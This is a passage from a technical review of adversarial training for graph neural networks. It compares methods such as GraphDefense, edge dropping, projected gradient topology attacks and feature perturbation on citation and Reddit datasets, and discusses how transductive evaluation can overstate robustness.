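A negative or fractional citation link makes no sense in a real network, and an attacker could not create one. Wang and colleagues argued that this restriction applies only to the attacker. A developer making training graphs may use any matrix that helps, and dropping the restriction gives a larger set of perturbations to search. In the invented example, a link of half strength between v and another −1 node lowers the neighbours' mean to −0.2. With β at 0.8, v's score falls to −0.06, so even half a link changes the class. Fractional changes also suit gradient-based search, because a gradient estimates the effect of a small change accurately but often estimates the effect of changing a whole edge badly. The drawback is that the model is trained on graphs unlike any it will meet in use.

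Wang and colleagues define the loss ℓ as the highest class score minus the score of the node's label, so it is zero whenever the model classifies the node correctly. A gradient attack can't start from such a node, because the loss stays at zero under any sufficiently small change. Their algorithm for discrete edits avoids this problem by specifying cross-entropy instead.

### The case for pseudo-labels

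Wang and colleagues used pseudo-labels because graph datasets have few real labels. If the developer attacks only the 140 labelled papers in Cora, nearly all the perturbations fall on them and their neighbours. A two-layer GCN uses information from at most two hops away, so a test paper four hops from the nearest labelled one doesn't affect any prediction included in the loss. Wang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training cannot reach such a paper, and that papers with no path to a labelled one gain nothing from it. Once every node has a pseudo-label, any node can be a target in training. They were encouraged by *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, which had found that training on some of a model's own predictions improves accuracy when labels are scarce.

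Training on attacked labelled nodes can help a distant test node if its neighbourhood resembles theirs, so the conclusion about distant nodes is too strong. A GCN uses the same weight matrices for every node, just as the invented model uses the same β. In that model, retraining on v changed the score of w without any assumption that the two were connected.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. With few labelled nodes, the model trains on few kinds of attacked neighbourhood and may fit those nodes without learning to generalise. Pseudo-labels add variety but also mistakes. The undefended GCN in these experiments was about 84% accurate on Cora, and step 4 trains the new model to repeat its errors. Labels were also less scarce than usual, because Wang and colleagues used 15% of each citation network for training. On Cora that is about 406 papers, nearly three times the usual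 number.

### Perturbed graphs made once or remade

Global-AT attacks the model once, before the final training, and keeps the resulting graph. Tang and colleagues also made their perturbed graphs in advance. Making the graphs in advance takes little computation, since Global-AT requires only 267 single-edge attacks on Cora.

However, the stored graph may no longer be the worst case once the model's weights change. Training can then reduce the loss on that graph to nearly zero without making the model much harder to attack.

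Regenerating the perturbed graph during training solves this but requires more computation. Rerunning Global-AT's attacks after each of 200 training steps would take 53,400 attacks on Cora instead of 267. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by attacking a whole group with one search and by using the latest model in each round, but each update of the perturbed matrix still takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Feng and colleagues likewise recalculated their feature perturbations from the model's current weights in every iteration. They expected this to work better than a fixed penalty because the perturbations adapt as the model changes.

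It is hard to say how much robustness comes from remaking the perturbed graphs, because Global-AT and GraphDefense also differ in their labels, the kind of edits they make and their use of clean nodes.

### Dropping edges at random

Along with their attacks, Dai and colleagues proposed a substitute that takes much less computation. They expected that adding attacked graphs to a model's training data would make it more robust, since a graph with a given number of nodes has only finitely many possible structures. They did not test this on node classification, where they instead removed random edges from the whole graph in each training step, without running any attack. They described this as a form of adversarial training that takes little computation.

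They then repeated their earlier attacks, which could delete one link within two hops of the target. The table shows how many percentage points RL-S2V lowered a GCN's accuracy by. Pubmed is a third citation network, and Finance is the network of e-commerce transactions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random edge dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Citeseer | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Pubmed | 7.1 | 6.6 |
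| Finance | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Accuracy on the clean graphs stayed within one percentage point of its earlier value. Dai and colleagues reported an overall improvement of about 1% and acknowledged that it was not large.

These conditions favoured the defence, because both the training and the attack removed edges. But random removal imitates an attack poorly. When training drops one of v's two links at random, half the time it removes the link to the −1 neighbour and makes v easier to classify, whereas an attacker would always remove the link to the +1 neighbour. For a node with many links, a random deletion will seldom remove one that matters for its classification.

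Most attackers prefer adding links to deleting them. Jin and colleagues found that Metattack, a poisoning attack on the whole graph, added 226 links and deleted 27 when given a budget of 5% of Cora's edges. Edge dropping only removes links, so it doesn't train a model to handle harmful additions.

Chen and colleagues tested edge dropping against two attacks that can add links. They measured its defence rate, the fraction by which a defence lowers an attack's success rate. Against Nettack, the rate was 3.5% on Cora, 2.0% on Citeseer and 1.5% on Pol.Blogs. Against the fast gradient attack, the rates on the same networks were −0.5%, −2.9% and zero, so the attack succeeded slightly more often with edge dropping than without it on two of the three.

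Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, blamed the failure to distinguish useful edges from harmful ones. Before training the model, they deleted every link between two papers with no words in common. They attacked 40 papers in Cora-ML with Nettack, and the GCN classified 24 of them correctly with this cleaning step and only 1 without it. Their method is not adversarial training, and an attacker who knew about it could choose new neighbours that share a word or two with the target. But the result suggests that removing harmful edges helps a model more than training it to tolerate missing edges in general.

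### What GraphDefense gained on citation networks

Wang and colleagues compared their method with edge dropping and with discrete edits. In one test, they attacked groups of 100 nodes, changing 100 edges per group on Cora and 70 on Citeseer, which has fewer links. In the other, they attacked one node at a time and changed one edge. They describe the attacks as white-box. The table gives the share of nodes that each model classified correctly.

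| Training | Cora, no attack | Cora, 100 edges against 100 nodes | Cora, 1 edge against 1 node | Citeseer, no attack | Citeseer, 70 edges against 100 nodes | Citeseer, 1 edge against 1 node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.845 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.743 | 0.396 | 0.440 |
| Random edge dropping | 0.834 | 0.474 | 0.374 | 0.741 | 0.410 | 0.452 |
| Discrete edits | 0.830 | 0.492 | 0.554 | 0.739 | 0.404 | 0.552 |
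| GraphDefense | 0.849 | 0.692 | 0.540 | 0.741 | 0.628 | 0.632 |

GraphDefense did far better than the alternatives when the attacker targeted a group. Compared with the undefended model, it raised accuracy under attack by 28 percentage points on Cora and 23 on Citeseer. Edge dropping raised it by 7 points on Cora and 1 on Citeseer, and discrete edits raised it by 8 and 1.

Training on discrete edits helped much more against single-edge attacks, and on Cora it narrowly beat GraphDefense, by 0.554 to 0.540. Wang and colleagues suggested that this kind of training may be better suited to attacks on single nodes. But the lead is only 1.4 points, and GraphDefense won the same test on Citeseer by 8 points.

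The way they made the discrete edits may explain more. As printed, their algorithm adds or deletes one edge for the whole attacked group and then returns the graph. If they ran it that way, the model was trained on graphs with a single changed edge and then tested against attacks that changed 70 or 100. That would explain the poor results against group attacks and the much better ones against single-edge attacks. GraphDefense can alter many entries of the matrix at once, so part of its advantage may come from training on stronger attacks, whether or not fractional links are useful in themselves.

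The improvement was greatest for nodes with few links. On Citeseer, GraphDefense multiplied accuracy on nodes with two links by about six under group attacks and by about three under single-node attacks. Under group attacks, edge dropping and discrete edits lowered accuracy on some better-connected nodes, but GraphDefense did not.

GraphDefense lost almost no accuracy on the clean graphs, which is striking given the conflict between v and w in the invented example. The pseudo-labels may be responsible, because they can improve a model's accuracy even without an attack. We can't tell from the table, which has no row for a model trained on pseudo-labels and clean graphs alone. A later method also seems to avoid losing accuracy on clean graphs. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) reports better accuracy than earlier adversarial training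 both under attack and on clean graphs, and calls the result on clean graphs surprising.

### A much larger graph

Wang and colleagues also tested their method on a network of 232,965 Reddit posts with 11.6 million links. A full adjacency matrix for this network would have about 54 billion entries, so they could not adjust it directly. They used GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that averages over a random sample of each node's neighbours, and perturbed the graph within small batches of nodes. Changing one edge had little effect here, so they attacked groups of 128 nodes with up to 300 changed edges, or about 2.3 per node.

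| Edges changed per group | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.942 | 0.800 | 0.695 | 0.569 | 0.478 | 0.353 |
| GraphDefense | 0.919 | 0.839 | 0.802 | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.697 |

This time the defence lowered accuracy on the clean graph by about 2 points, but raised it by 4 points with 50 changed edges and by 34 points with 300. Retraining on perturbed features gave similar accuracy under the larger attacks but lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 8 points.

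The undefended model lost more accuracy than expected from such a small attack. The average post has about 100 links, so two extra neighbours should hardly change the average over its neighbours. This may be because the attack changed the short lists of sampled neighbours, in which each link counts for much more. If so, an attacker who could only edit the full graph would do less damage, because GraphSAGE might not sample the new links. Wang and colleagues noted that sampling makes direct edits to the original graph less effective, and compared sampling to edge dropping.

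They described Reddit as an inductive dataset and considered their pseudo-labelling framework especially important there. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that pseudo-labels bring distant test nodes into training, because a test node absent from the training graph can't receive a pseudo-label. Either the pseudo-labels covered only nodes in the training graph, in which case the gain on the test nodes came through the shared weights, or the test was not strictly inductive.

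### How many nodes to attack in each round

GraphDefense leaves the developer to decide how many attacked and clean nodes to draw in each round. Wang and colleagues tried eight combinations on Cora. Their table does not make clear which axis counts the attacked nodes, but only one reading fits the rest of the paper. They warn that too large a share of attacked nodes lowers accuracy, and the best value, 0.692, matches their main result on Cora. On that reading, accuracy under attack was as follows:

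| | 100 clean nodes | 200 clean nodes | 300 clean nodes | 400 clean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attacked nodes | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.616 | 0.622 |
| 200 attacked nodes | 0.522 | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.550 |

The number of attacked nodes affected accuracy more than the ratio of attacked to clean nodes, which Wang and colleagues focus on when discussing these results. With one attacked node for every clean node, accuracy fell from 0.634 with 100 of each to 0.540 with 200 of each. With one attacked node for every two clean ones, it fell from 0.692 with 100 attacked nodes to 0.550 with 200. Doubling the number of attacked nodes lowered accuracy in every column, by between 6 and 15 points, and adding clean nodes did not make up for it.

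The larger attacked group may have altered so much of the graph that the model could no longer learn much from neighbours, as when training pushes β too low for w. The main comparison used the best of these eight settings. If Wang and colleagues chose it by its accuracy on the same nodes they later reported, 0.692 is somewhat inflated, since most of the other settings gave between 0.52 and 0.63. Even the worst setting, at 0.522, was above the 0.492 they reported for discrete edits.

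## Are there cheaper ways than one perturbed graph per node?

Making a separate perturbed graph for each node takes a great deal of computation. Feng and colleagues rejected the approach because of the memory it would take, though that turns out to be a weak objection. Developers have reduced the computation in two ways. Some search for a single perturbed graph that harms many nodes at once. Others perturb the node features, or the hidden values that the network computes from them, instead of the edges.

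### What a separate graph for every node would cost

A full adjacency matrix for Cora has about 7.3 million entries. At four bytes per entry, one matrix takes 29 MB, and one for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes would take 79 GB. For NELL, a network of 65,755 entities and relations and the largest graph in Feng and colleagues' experiments, one full matrix per node would take about 1.1 million GB.

Storing only the attacker's edits avoids nearly all of this storage. Each edit needs two node numbers, because the original graph shows whether the edit adds a link or deletes one. One edit per node takes 22 kB for Cora and 526 kB for NELL. Five edits per node take 108 kB for Cora.

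Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and every node needs a new one-edit attack at each step. On Cora, that makes 2.7 million attacks, followed by 2.7 million predictions on the resulting graphs. Attacking only the 140 labelled nodes reduces this to 140,000 of each. If the developer instead updates a single shared graph with 20 gradient steps per training step, the attack needs 20,000 gradient computations, regardless of how many nodes it targets. The difference in computation is smaller than these counts suggest, because an attack on one node only has to process a small neighbourhood, while a shared attack has to process the whole graph at each gradient step.

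### Searching for one harmful graph

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gave each pair of nodes a number s, which is 1 if the attacker changes that pair and 0 if not. The perturbed adjacency matrix is then

A′ = A + C ∘ S

where S holds the values of s and ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. C contains +1 for every unlinked pair and −1 for every linked pair, so setting s to 1 adds a missing link or deletes an existing one. The attacker wants the values of s that most raise the model's total loss, while their sum stays within the budget Δ.

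Cora has 3.7 million of these yes-or-no choices, far too many to search. Xu and colleagues therefore let each s take any value between 0 and 1, which amounts to allowing links of fractional strength. The loss then changes smoothly with every s, and the attack can improve all the values together:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every s, and move each s a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
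2. Replace the results with the nearest values that lie between 0 and 1 and fit the budget. This step is called projection.
3. Repeat, 200 times in their experiments.
4. Turn the fractions into a real graph by random sampling.

The invented model from the earlier sections shows why many small steps can work better than one large one. Node v has feature 0.5 and neighbours with features +1 and −1, and with β = 0.8 it scores +0.10. Let s₁ stand for deleting its link to the +1 neighbour and s₂ for adding a link to another −1 node. The score becomes

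0.1 − 0.8 × (s₁ + s₂) / (2 − s₁ + s₂)

The fast gradient attack ranked these two edits equally, although the deletion does three times as much damage. The table traces the projected gradient attack with a budget of one edit and a step size of 0.75. Each cell lists the deletion's value, then the addition's. The slopes are the rates at which the score falls as each s rises.

| Step | Slopes | Values after the gradient step | Values after projection |
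|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.28 | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.59, 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.68, 0.20 | 1.10, 0.56 | 0.77, 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.93, 0.17 | 1.47, 0.36 | 1.00, 0.00 |

The slopes are equal only at the starting point. Once both edits are partly in place, the slope for the deletion is nearly twice as steep, and after four steps the attack keeps only the deletion. But a real network's loss can have many local peaks, so the search may stop at a poor one.

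In the second step in the table, the values 0.69 and 0.51 add up to 1.20, which is over the budget of 1, so projection subtracts 0.10 from each. In general, the attack subtracts the same amount μ from every value, then clips the results to between 0 and 1. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, μ is zero. Xu and colleagues proved that this gives the nearest permitted point.

With millions of values, μ has no simple formula, because the number of values that need clipping depends on μ. The total never increases as μ rises, so the attack can find μ by bisection. It starts with a range that must contain μ, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains μ, and repeats. Twenty halvings narrow a range of width 2 to about two millionths.

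The final sampling step treats each fraction as the probability of making that edit. Xu and colleagues drew 20 random graphs this way, discarded those over the budget, and kept the one that caused the most errors. If the fractions add up to exactly Δ, the draws contain Δ edits on average, so a substantial share of them will be over the budget.

They tried two versions of the loss. One is cross-entropy, which keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so the attack can use edits on nodes that are already misclassified. The other compares the probability of the correct class with that of the most likely wrong class, and a node stops affecting this loss once the wrong class leads by a set margin. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test nodes that a GCN with fixed weights misclassified when each attack could change 5% of the edges.

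| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| Deleting links within classes and adding links between them | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy gradient attack | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| Projected gradient, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| Projected gradient, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

The greedy attack is the fairest comparison, since Metattack is designed for victims that retrain on the altered graph. On Cora, the projected gradient attack added 9.8 percentage points of error and the greedy attack added 7.0. If the 9.8-point increase held across the whole graph, the 271 permitted edits would cause about 265 extra errors, or roughly one per edit.

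### Training on the shared graph

To train a model, Xu and colleagues alternated between this attack and ordinary weight updates:

1. Start from the values of s left over from the previous round, and run 20 steps of the attack on the current model.
2. Adjust the weights once to lower the loss on the resulting graph.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.

Reusing the old values of s saves work, because the weights change little in one round and the previous graph is still a good starting point. The procedure still needs about 21,000 gradient computations, compared with 200 for ordinary training. The training loop leaves out the sampling step, so the model trains on links of fractional strength, as in GraphDefense, but here the strengths stay between 0 and 1 and the total change stays within the budget. Xu and colleagues also doubled the number of hidden values per node from 16 to 32 to give the model more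 capacity for a harder task.

They compared this objective with that of a poisoning attack, which has almost the same formula in the opposite order. Writing L for the model's loss and W for its weights,

min over W of [ max over s of L ] ≥ max over s of [ min over W of L ]

The left side of the inequality describes evasion, where the attacker responds to fixed weights, and the right side describes poisoning, where the developer retrains on a graph the attacker has fixed. Whoever moves second has the advantage, so even perfect adversarial training leaves a worst-case loss at least as high as the one a poisoning attacker could force on a perfectly retrained model. Real attacks and training only approximate these optima, so measured results may not follow the inequality.

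After training with a 5% budget, the model misclassified 22.0% of Cora test nodes under attack, compared with 28.0% for the undefended GCN. On Citeseer the rate fell from 36.0% to 32.2%. Error on the clean graphs hardly changed, at 18.1% for Cora and 28.7% for Citeseer. The defence removed about 60% of the error that the attack added on Cora and half on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues ran the attack on the retrained model, which is a harder test than reusing graphs made for another model. But they tested evasion in the transductive setting, and Gosch and colleagues later found that this setting had distorted results of this kind.

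They then varied both budgets on Cora. Each cell gives the percentage of test nodes misclassified.

| Training budget | No attack | Attack changes 5% of edges | Attack changes 10% | Attack changes 15% | Attack changes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 18.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| 5% of edges | 18.2 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| 10% of edges | 19.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
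| 15% of edges | 20.2 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| 20% of edges | 21.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

The model trained with the same budget as the attacker performed best under every attack. Training at 5% gave almost no protection when the attacker could change 10% of the edges. Xu and colleagues recommended training at 10%, which lowered accuracy on the clean graph by about one percentage point.

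That small cost may be particular to citation networks. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* includes Xu and colleagues' method as a baseline and reports its accuracy on clean graphs. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed it was slightly more accurate than an ordinary GCN. On three networks where linked nodes often belong to different classes, it did much worse:

| Network | Ordinary GCN | Xu and colleagues' method |
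|---|---|---|
| Penn94 | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Chameleon | 64.6% | 59.7% |
| Squirrel | 50.7% | 39.0% |

Pei, Yang and Shen (2023), in *HC-Ref*, argued for training on the clean graph as well as the perturbed one. They kept Xu and colleagues' attack but added one penalty for differences in the model's hidden values between the two graphs and another for differences in its predicted classes. They train the corresponding parts of the network in separate phases. The model can then still learn from each node's correct neighbours while it learns to tolerate the perturbed graph.

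### Graphs too large for a number on every pair

On Cora, 3.7 million values of s take about 15 MB. The Reddit network that Wang and colleagues used has about 27 billion pairs, so the values alone would take 109 GB, before any gradient. Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues introduced in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), avoids this by working on a random sample of pairs:

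1. Draw a random block of pairs and set s to 0 for each.
2. Take a gradient step and project onto the budget, for the pairs in the block only. All other pairs stay as they are in the original graph.
3. Keep the pairs whose s has grown, discard those that have stayed near 0, and fill their places with new random pairs.
4. After many rounds, stop replacing pairs so that the remaining values can settle, and then sample a real graph as before.

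The attack's memory use now grows with the block size and the number of existing edges instead of the number of node pairs. The values for a block of one million pairs take up 4 MB, although the block covers one in 27,000 of Reddit's pairs at a time.

Such a small sample can work because an attacker rarely needs one particular edge. If changing 1% of pairs would do useful damage, a block of a million pairs would contain about 10,000 of them. If an attack depended on a few specific links, the block probably wouldn't contain them. The block must also be larger than the budget, since the attack can only change pairs in the block. On Reddit, a budget of 5% of the edges is 580,000 changes, more than half of a million-pair block.

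Gosch and colleagues used PR-BCD for adversarial training, along with a variant, LR-BCD, that also limits the changes at each node.

### Perturbing node features

A feature can change by a small amount, so an attack on features needs no relaxation and no sampling. Feng and colleagues' method, GraphAT, looks for the change to a node's features that makes its prediction differ most from those of its neighbours:

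rᵢ = argmax over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of Σⱼ D( f(xᵢ + r), f(xⱼ) )

Here xᵢ holds the features of node i, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and D measures how far apart two predicted distributions are. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted sum of these differences over all nodes. This teaches the model to give linked nodes similar predictions even when someone has tampered with one of them.

The method approximates rᵢ with a single gradient step of length ε. Each training step therefore needs only one extra backward pass to compute the perturbations and one extra forward pass to compute the penalty. The penalty compares predictions with each other rather than with labels, so it can include every node in the graph.

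Feng and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on clean data. GraphAT raised it from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora, from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer and from 61.2% to 62.3% on NELL. In their only robustness test, they applied GraphAT's own perturbations with ε = 0.01. These lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy by a relative 21.1% on Citeseer and 6.6% on Cora, and GraphAT's by 4.1% and 1.6%. They did not test attacks on edges. Pei and colleagues said there was no evidence that feature-based methods in general defend against attacks on the graph's structure.

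Virtual adversarial training is a related technique that needs no label because it compares a node's perturbed prediction with its own clean prediction. The difference between the two is at its minimum, zero, when there is no perturbation, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction for the perturbation. The standard solution is to move the features a tiny random distance first and compute the gradient from there. *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) adapts this to graphs, where perturbing one node also changes its neighbours' predictions. One version perturbs only nodes that are far apart, and the other optimises the perturbations for all nodes together. Feng and colleagues added a virtual adversarial penalty to GraphAT, which raised accuracy on NELL to 64.7% but made little difference on the two citation networks.

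FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs, 2020) reduces computation further. It takes several gradient steps on the features and uses the same backward passes to collect gradients for the weights, so little of the computation serves only the attack. Its main purpose is to improve accuracy on clean data, so *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2022) lists it among methods that create extra training data by modifying features.

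Perturbing features can mean searching over more numbers than perturbing edges. Cora has 2,708 papers with 1,433 features each, or 3.9 million feature values, which is slightly more than its number of pairs of papers. Perturbing features there still takes less computation because it needs fewer gradient steps and no separate graphs. Reddit, with 602 features per post, has 140 million feature values and 27 billion pairs of posts, so searching over features takes far less computation.

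### Perturbing hidden layers

The hidden values inside a network are often fewer still. A GCN with 16 hidden values per node has about 43,000 of them on Cora. *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks* (2019) proposed perturbing the first hidden layer. Its values already combine features with links, so changing them indirectly represents a change to the graph. *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022) also makes the search smaller. It approximates the graph with a limited number of eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which describe its large-scale structure, and perturbs those.

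PerturbEmbedding, the method in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, extends the hidden-layer approach to every layer. It adds a perturbation Δ of limited size to the hidden values H. The perturbation can be random noise or the output of a second network, the generator, which is trained to raise the loss while the main network is trained to lower it. The generator replaces the repeated gradient steps of earlier attacks. The paper reports that this took less time on Cora than perturbing features, edges or weights, and only a little more than ordinary training.

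The following table gives a GCN's accuracy on clean graphs.

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.3% | 76.7% | 64.6% | 50.7% |
| Random hidden-layer noise | 88.1% | 78.0% | 67.9% | 51.1% |
| Generated hidden-layer perturbations | 87.8% | 78.6% | 68.5% | 56.5% |

Random noise did about as well as the generator overall. Noise did better in 11 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the generator did better in 10. Much of the benefit for clean accuracy therefore seems to come from training on varied inputs rather than from finding the worst ones. The paper compares other adversarial training methods with whichever of PerturbEmbedding's two versions scored higher on each dataset, which slightly inflates the method's results.

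Clean accuracy is a poor guide to performance under attack, where a worst-case perturbation ought to matter more. The paper tests Metattack and a projected gradient attack, each changing 5% of the edges, but presents the results only as charts. It also adds random links to two of the graphs and finds that all the perturbation methods help as the share of added links rises to 30%. This is a mild test, because random edits did little damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

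### Adding prompts to a frozen network

Developers increasingly start from a network already trained on a large set of unlabelled graphs and adjust it to a particular task. Retraining all of its weights adversarially would take a lot of computation. In *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026) left the existing weights fixed and trained prompts, which are vectors added to each node's values at the input of every layer. A small network computes each prompt from the node's current values. Their method trains 2.6% as many parameters as full retraining would.

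To train the prompts, they extended the projected gradient attack to change features and edges at the same time. The loss has three parts, which cover the perturbed graph, the clean graph and the difference between the model's predictions on the two. They started from a five-layer network trained on 2 million molecules and adapted it to seven sets of molecules with known properties, such as toxicity. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the seven sets. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. AdapterGNN, which also trains only a small part of the network, was the strongest of these competitors under attack. The clean result for adversarial prompting comes from the version trained against combined attacks.

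| Method | No attack | Edge attack | Edge and feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining all weights | 71.9% | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| AdapterGNN | 72.2% | 65.1% | 58.5% |
| Adversarial prompting | 73.3% | 72.4% | 68.9% |

The gains are large, but Zhang and colleagues did not train the competing methods adversarially, so the comparison doesn't show whether prompts work as well as adversarial training of the whole network. Their test on one set of molecules, BACE, suggests that the prompts add little robustness by themselves. With the clean loss alone, the prompted model scored 54.5% under the combined attack, below the 59.4% for ordinary retraining of all weights. With all three parts of the loss, it scored 78.1%.

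The attack may also have been weak. On HIV, the largest of the seven datasets, the model scored 77.5% on clean molecules and 79.6% under the edge attack. An attack that found harmful changes should not raise the score. Some of the increase may be chance, since repeated runs varied by more than a percentage point, but a search of only ten steps could easily have missed edits that would have lowered the score.

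It is also unclear what the attack represents. It could change up to 40% of each molecule's bonds, or about eight of the nineteen in an average molecule from the Tox21 toxicity set. The result is a different molecule, which may not have the labeled property.

Prompting mainly reduces the number of parameters to train. The developer still has to run the attack for every batch of molecules.

### Can a feature change imitate an edge change?

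If every edge change had the same effect as some feature change, a developer could train on features alone and still be protected against edge attacks. Wang and colleagues made this claim in the GraphDefense paper. Write E for the change that an attacker makes to the scaled adjacency matrix Â, and δ for a change to the features X. Without the nonlinear function σ, a two-layer GCN computes Â²XW, so the two changes have the same effect if

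Â²(X + δ) = (Â + E)²X

Solving for δ gives

δ = Â⁻²(Â + E)²X − X

One weakness of this derivation is that it removes σ, which real networks have between their layers. With σ in place, a feature change can at best reproduce the edge attack's effect on the first layer's hidden values. The second layer then combines those values using Â for the feature attack but Â + E for the edge attack, so the predictions can still differ.

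Second, the formula needs the inverse of Â, which may not exist. For example, if two papers cite each other and have no other links, every entry of their part of Â is 0.5. The first layer then gives both papers the average of their features, so they always receive the same prediction, however the features are changed. If an attacker deletes the link, each paper keeps its own features and their predictions can differ. No feature change can imitate that deletion, with or without σ. The same problem arises for any two linked nodes that share all their other neighbours, because their rows in Â are identical.

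Third, nothing in the derivation limits the size of δ. In the invented model, deleting v's link to the +1 neighbour lowers v's score by 0.80. Shifting the features of v and both its neighbours by the same amount shifts v's score by that amount, so imitating the deletion takes a shift of at least 0.80, which is large compared with the neighbours' features of +1 and −1. Adversarial training usually allows much smaller changes. Feng and colleagues found that GraphAT performed well with ε between 0.0001 and 0.01, and did significantly worse as ε increased. Training on such small feature changes may never include one that matches the effect of a harmful edge.

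Training on perturbed features can even make a model more vulnerable to added links. If an attacker changes v's own feature by r, v's score changes by (1 − β)r, so training can reduce the effect by raising β, which makes the model rely more on the neighbours. Resisting a harmful new neighbour required a lower β, and retraining on the added link reduced it from 0.8 to 0.55. A real network has many more weights and may be able to resist both attacks, but training on changes to a node's own features doesn't teach it to resist bad neighbours.

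PerturbEmbedding's version of the argument avoids the inverse, because it makes the change after the multiplication by the adjacency matrix:

(Â + E)XW₁ = ÂXW₁ + EXW₁

Adding EXW₁ to the first layer's values therefore imitates the edge change exactly in that layer, and applying σ does not alter this. The second layer needs its own perturbation because the altered edge affects its multiplication too. Perturbing every layer would provide one, but in the GCN experiments the method perturbed only the first layer's output. In the example of the two papers, the second layer would average them again.

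Zhang and colleagues offered a similar proof that suitable prompts can cancel any perturbation. They add prompts before the multiplication, so their formula again inverts the adjacency matrix. The formula also calculates each prompt from the perturbation, which the defender does not know. The small network that produces the prompts takes only the node's current values as input, and the proof does not show that the edges an attacker changed can be inferred from those values.

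The claim of equivalence is therefore false in general, although feature training can help against edge attacks in practice. On Reddit, Wang and colleagues' feature-trained model was 82.8% accurate after 100 edge changes per group and 68.0% after 300, within three points of GraphDefense both times, though it lost more clean accuracy. On Cora, the feature-trained model was 51% accurate under attack, while GraphDefense reached 69% in the test on groups of nodes. Wang and colleagues suggested that the type of feature may explain the difference, since Reddit's features are continuous and Cora's only record whether a word is present.

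## Did the reported gains come from adversarial training?

Most of the evasion tests described so far gave the model the clean graph, including the test nodes, during training and then attacked that graph. Gosch and colleagues argued that this setting overstates robustness, because a model can do well by storing information about the clean graph instead of learning to handle altered ones. They traced most of the gain from Xu and colleagues' method to self-training. When they kept the test nodes out of the training graph and used a more flexible network, adversarial training still helped, though how much varied a good deal between datasets.

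### A model that stores the clean graph

Suppose a developer trains an ordinary GCN on Cora, saves a copy of the graph, and adds one instruction that makes the finished model discard any version of the graph it is given and classify the saved copy instead. The copy is easy to store, since Cora's 5,429 links take up about 43 kB. An attacker can then change every link without changing any prediction.

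Gosch and colleagues state the consequences as two propositions. Write f for any trained model and f̃ for the same model with the saved copy added. The clean error, L(f), is the number of test nodes that f misclassifies on the clean graph G. The attacked error is the number it misclassifies on the worst permitted graph:

L_adv(f) = max over G′ ∈ B(G) of (test nodes that f misclassifies on G′)

Proposition 1 is

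L(f) = L(f̃) = L_adv(f̃)

The first two terms are equal because both models make the same predictions on the clean graph. The last two are equal because f̃ makes the same predictions on every graph. The saved copy is therefore perfectly robust and loses no clean accuracy. Here "perfectly robust" means only that attacks add no errors to those the model already makes without an attack.

On Cora, Xu and colleagues' adversarial training lowered a GCN's error under attack from 28.0% to 22.0%. Using a saved copy of the original graph would have lowered it to 18.2%, the error without an attack.

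Proposition 2 concerns the min-max objective itself. Let θ* be the weights that give the lowest clean error. Then

L_adv(f̃ with θ*) = min over θ of L_adv(f̃) ≤ min over θ of L_adv(f)

No adversarially trained model of the same design can do better under attack than the best ordinary model with a saved copy. The proof relies on the attacker being free to leave the graph unchanged, which means a model's error under attack can't be lower than its clean error. Adversarial training therefore can't push the error under attack below the lowest possible clean error, and f̃ with θ* already reaches that value under attack.

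Nobody can find θ* in practice, because that would require the test labels. Proposition 1 holds without them, and it is enough to show the flaw in the test. A model that ignores its input gets the best possible robustness score, yet it can't classify a new paper or respond to a genuine change in the citations. Gosch and colleagues point out that robustness to evasion matters mainly when the data can change for legitimate reasons, since the developer has to accept possibly malicious changes only in that case.

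The argument does not carry over to poisoning attacks, because the developer then has no clean copy to save.

### Why new nodes remove the shortcut

In the inductive setting, the developer trains on G, and a larger graph G⁺ with new nodes arrives afterwards. The attacker edits G⁺ before the model classifies it, and only the new nodes count towards the error:

L_adv(f) = E over G⁺ of [ max over G′ ∈ B(G⁺) of (new nodes that f misclassifies on G′) ]

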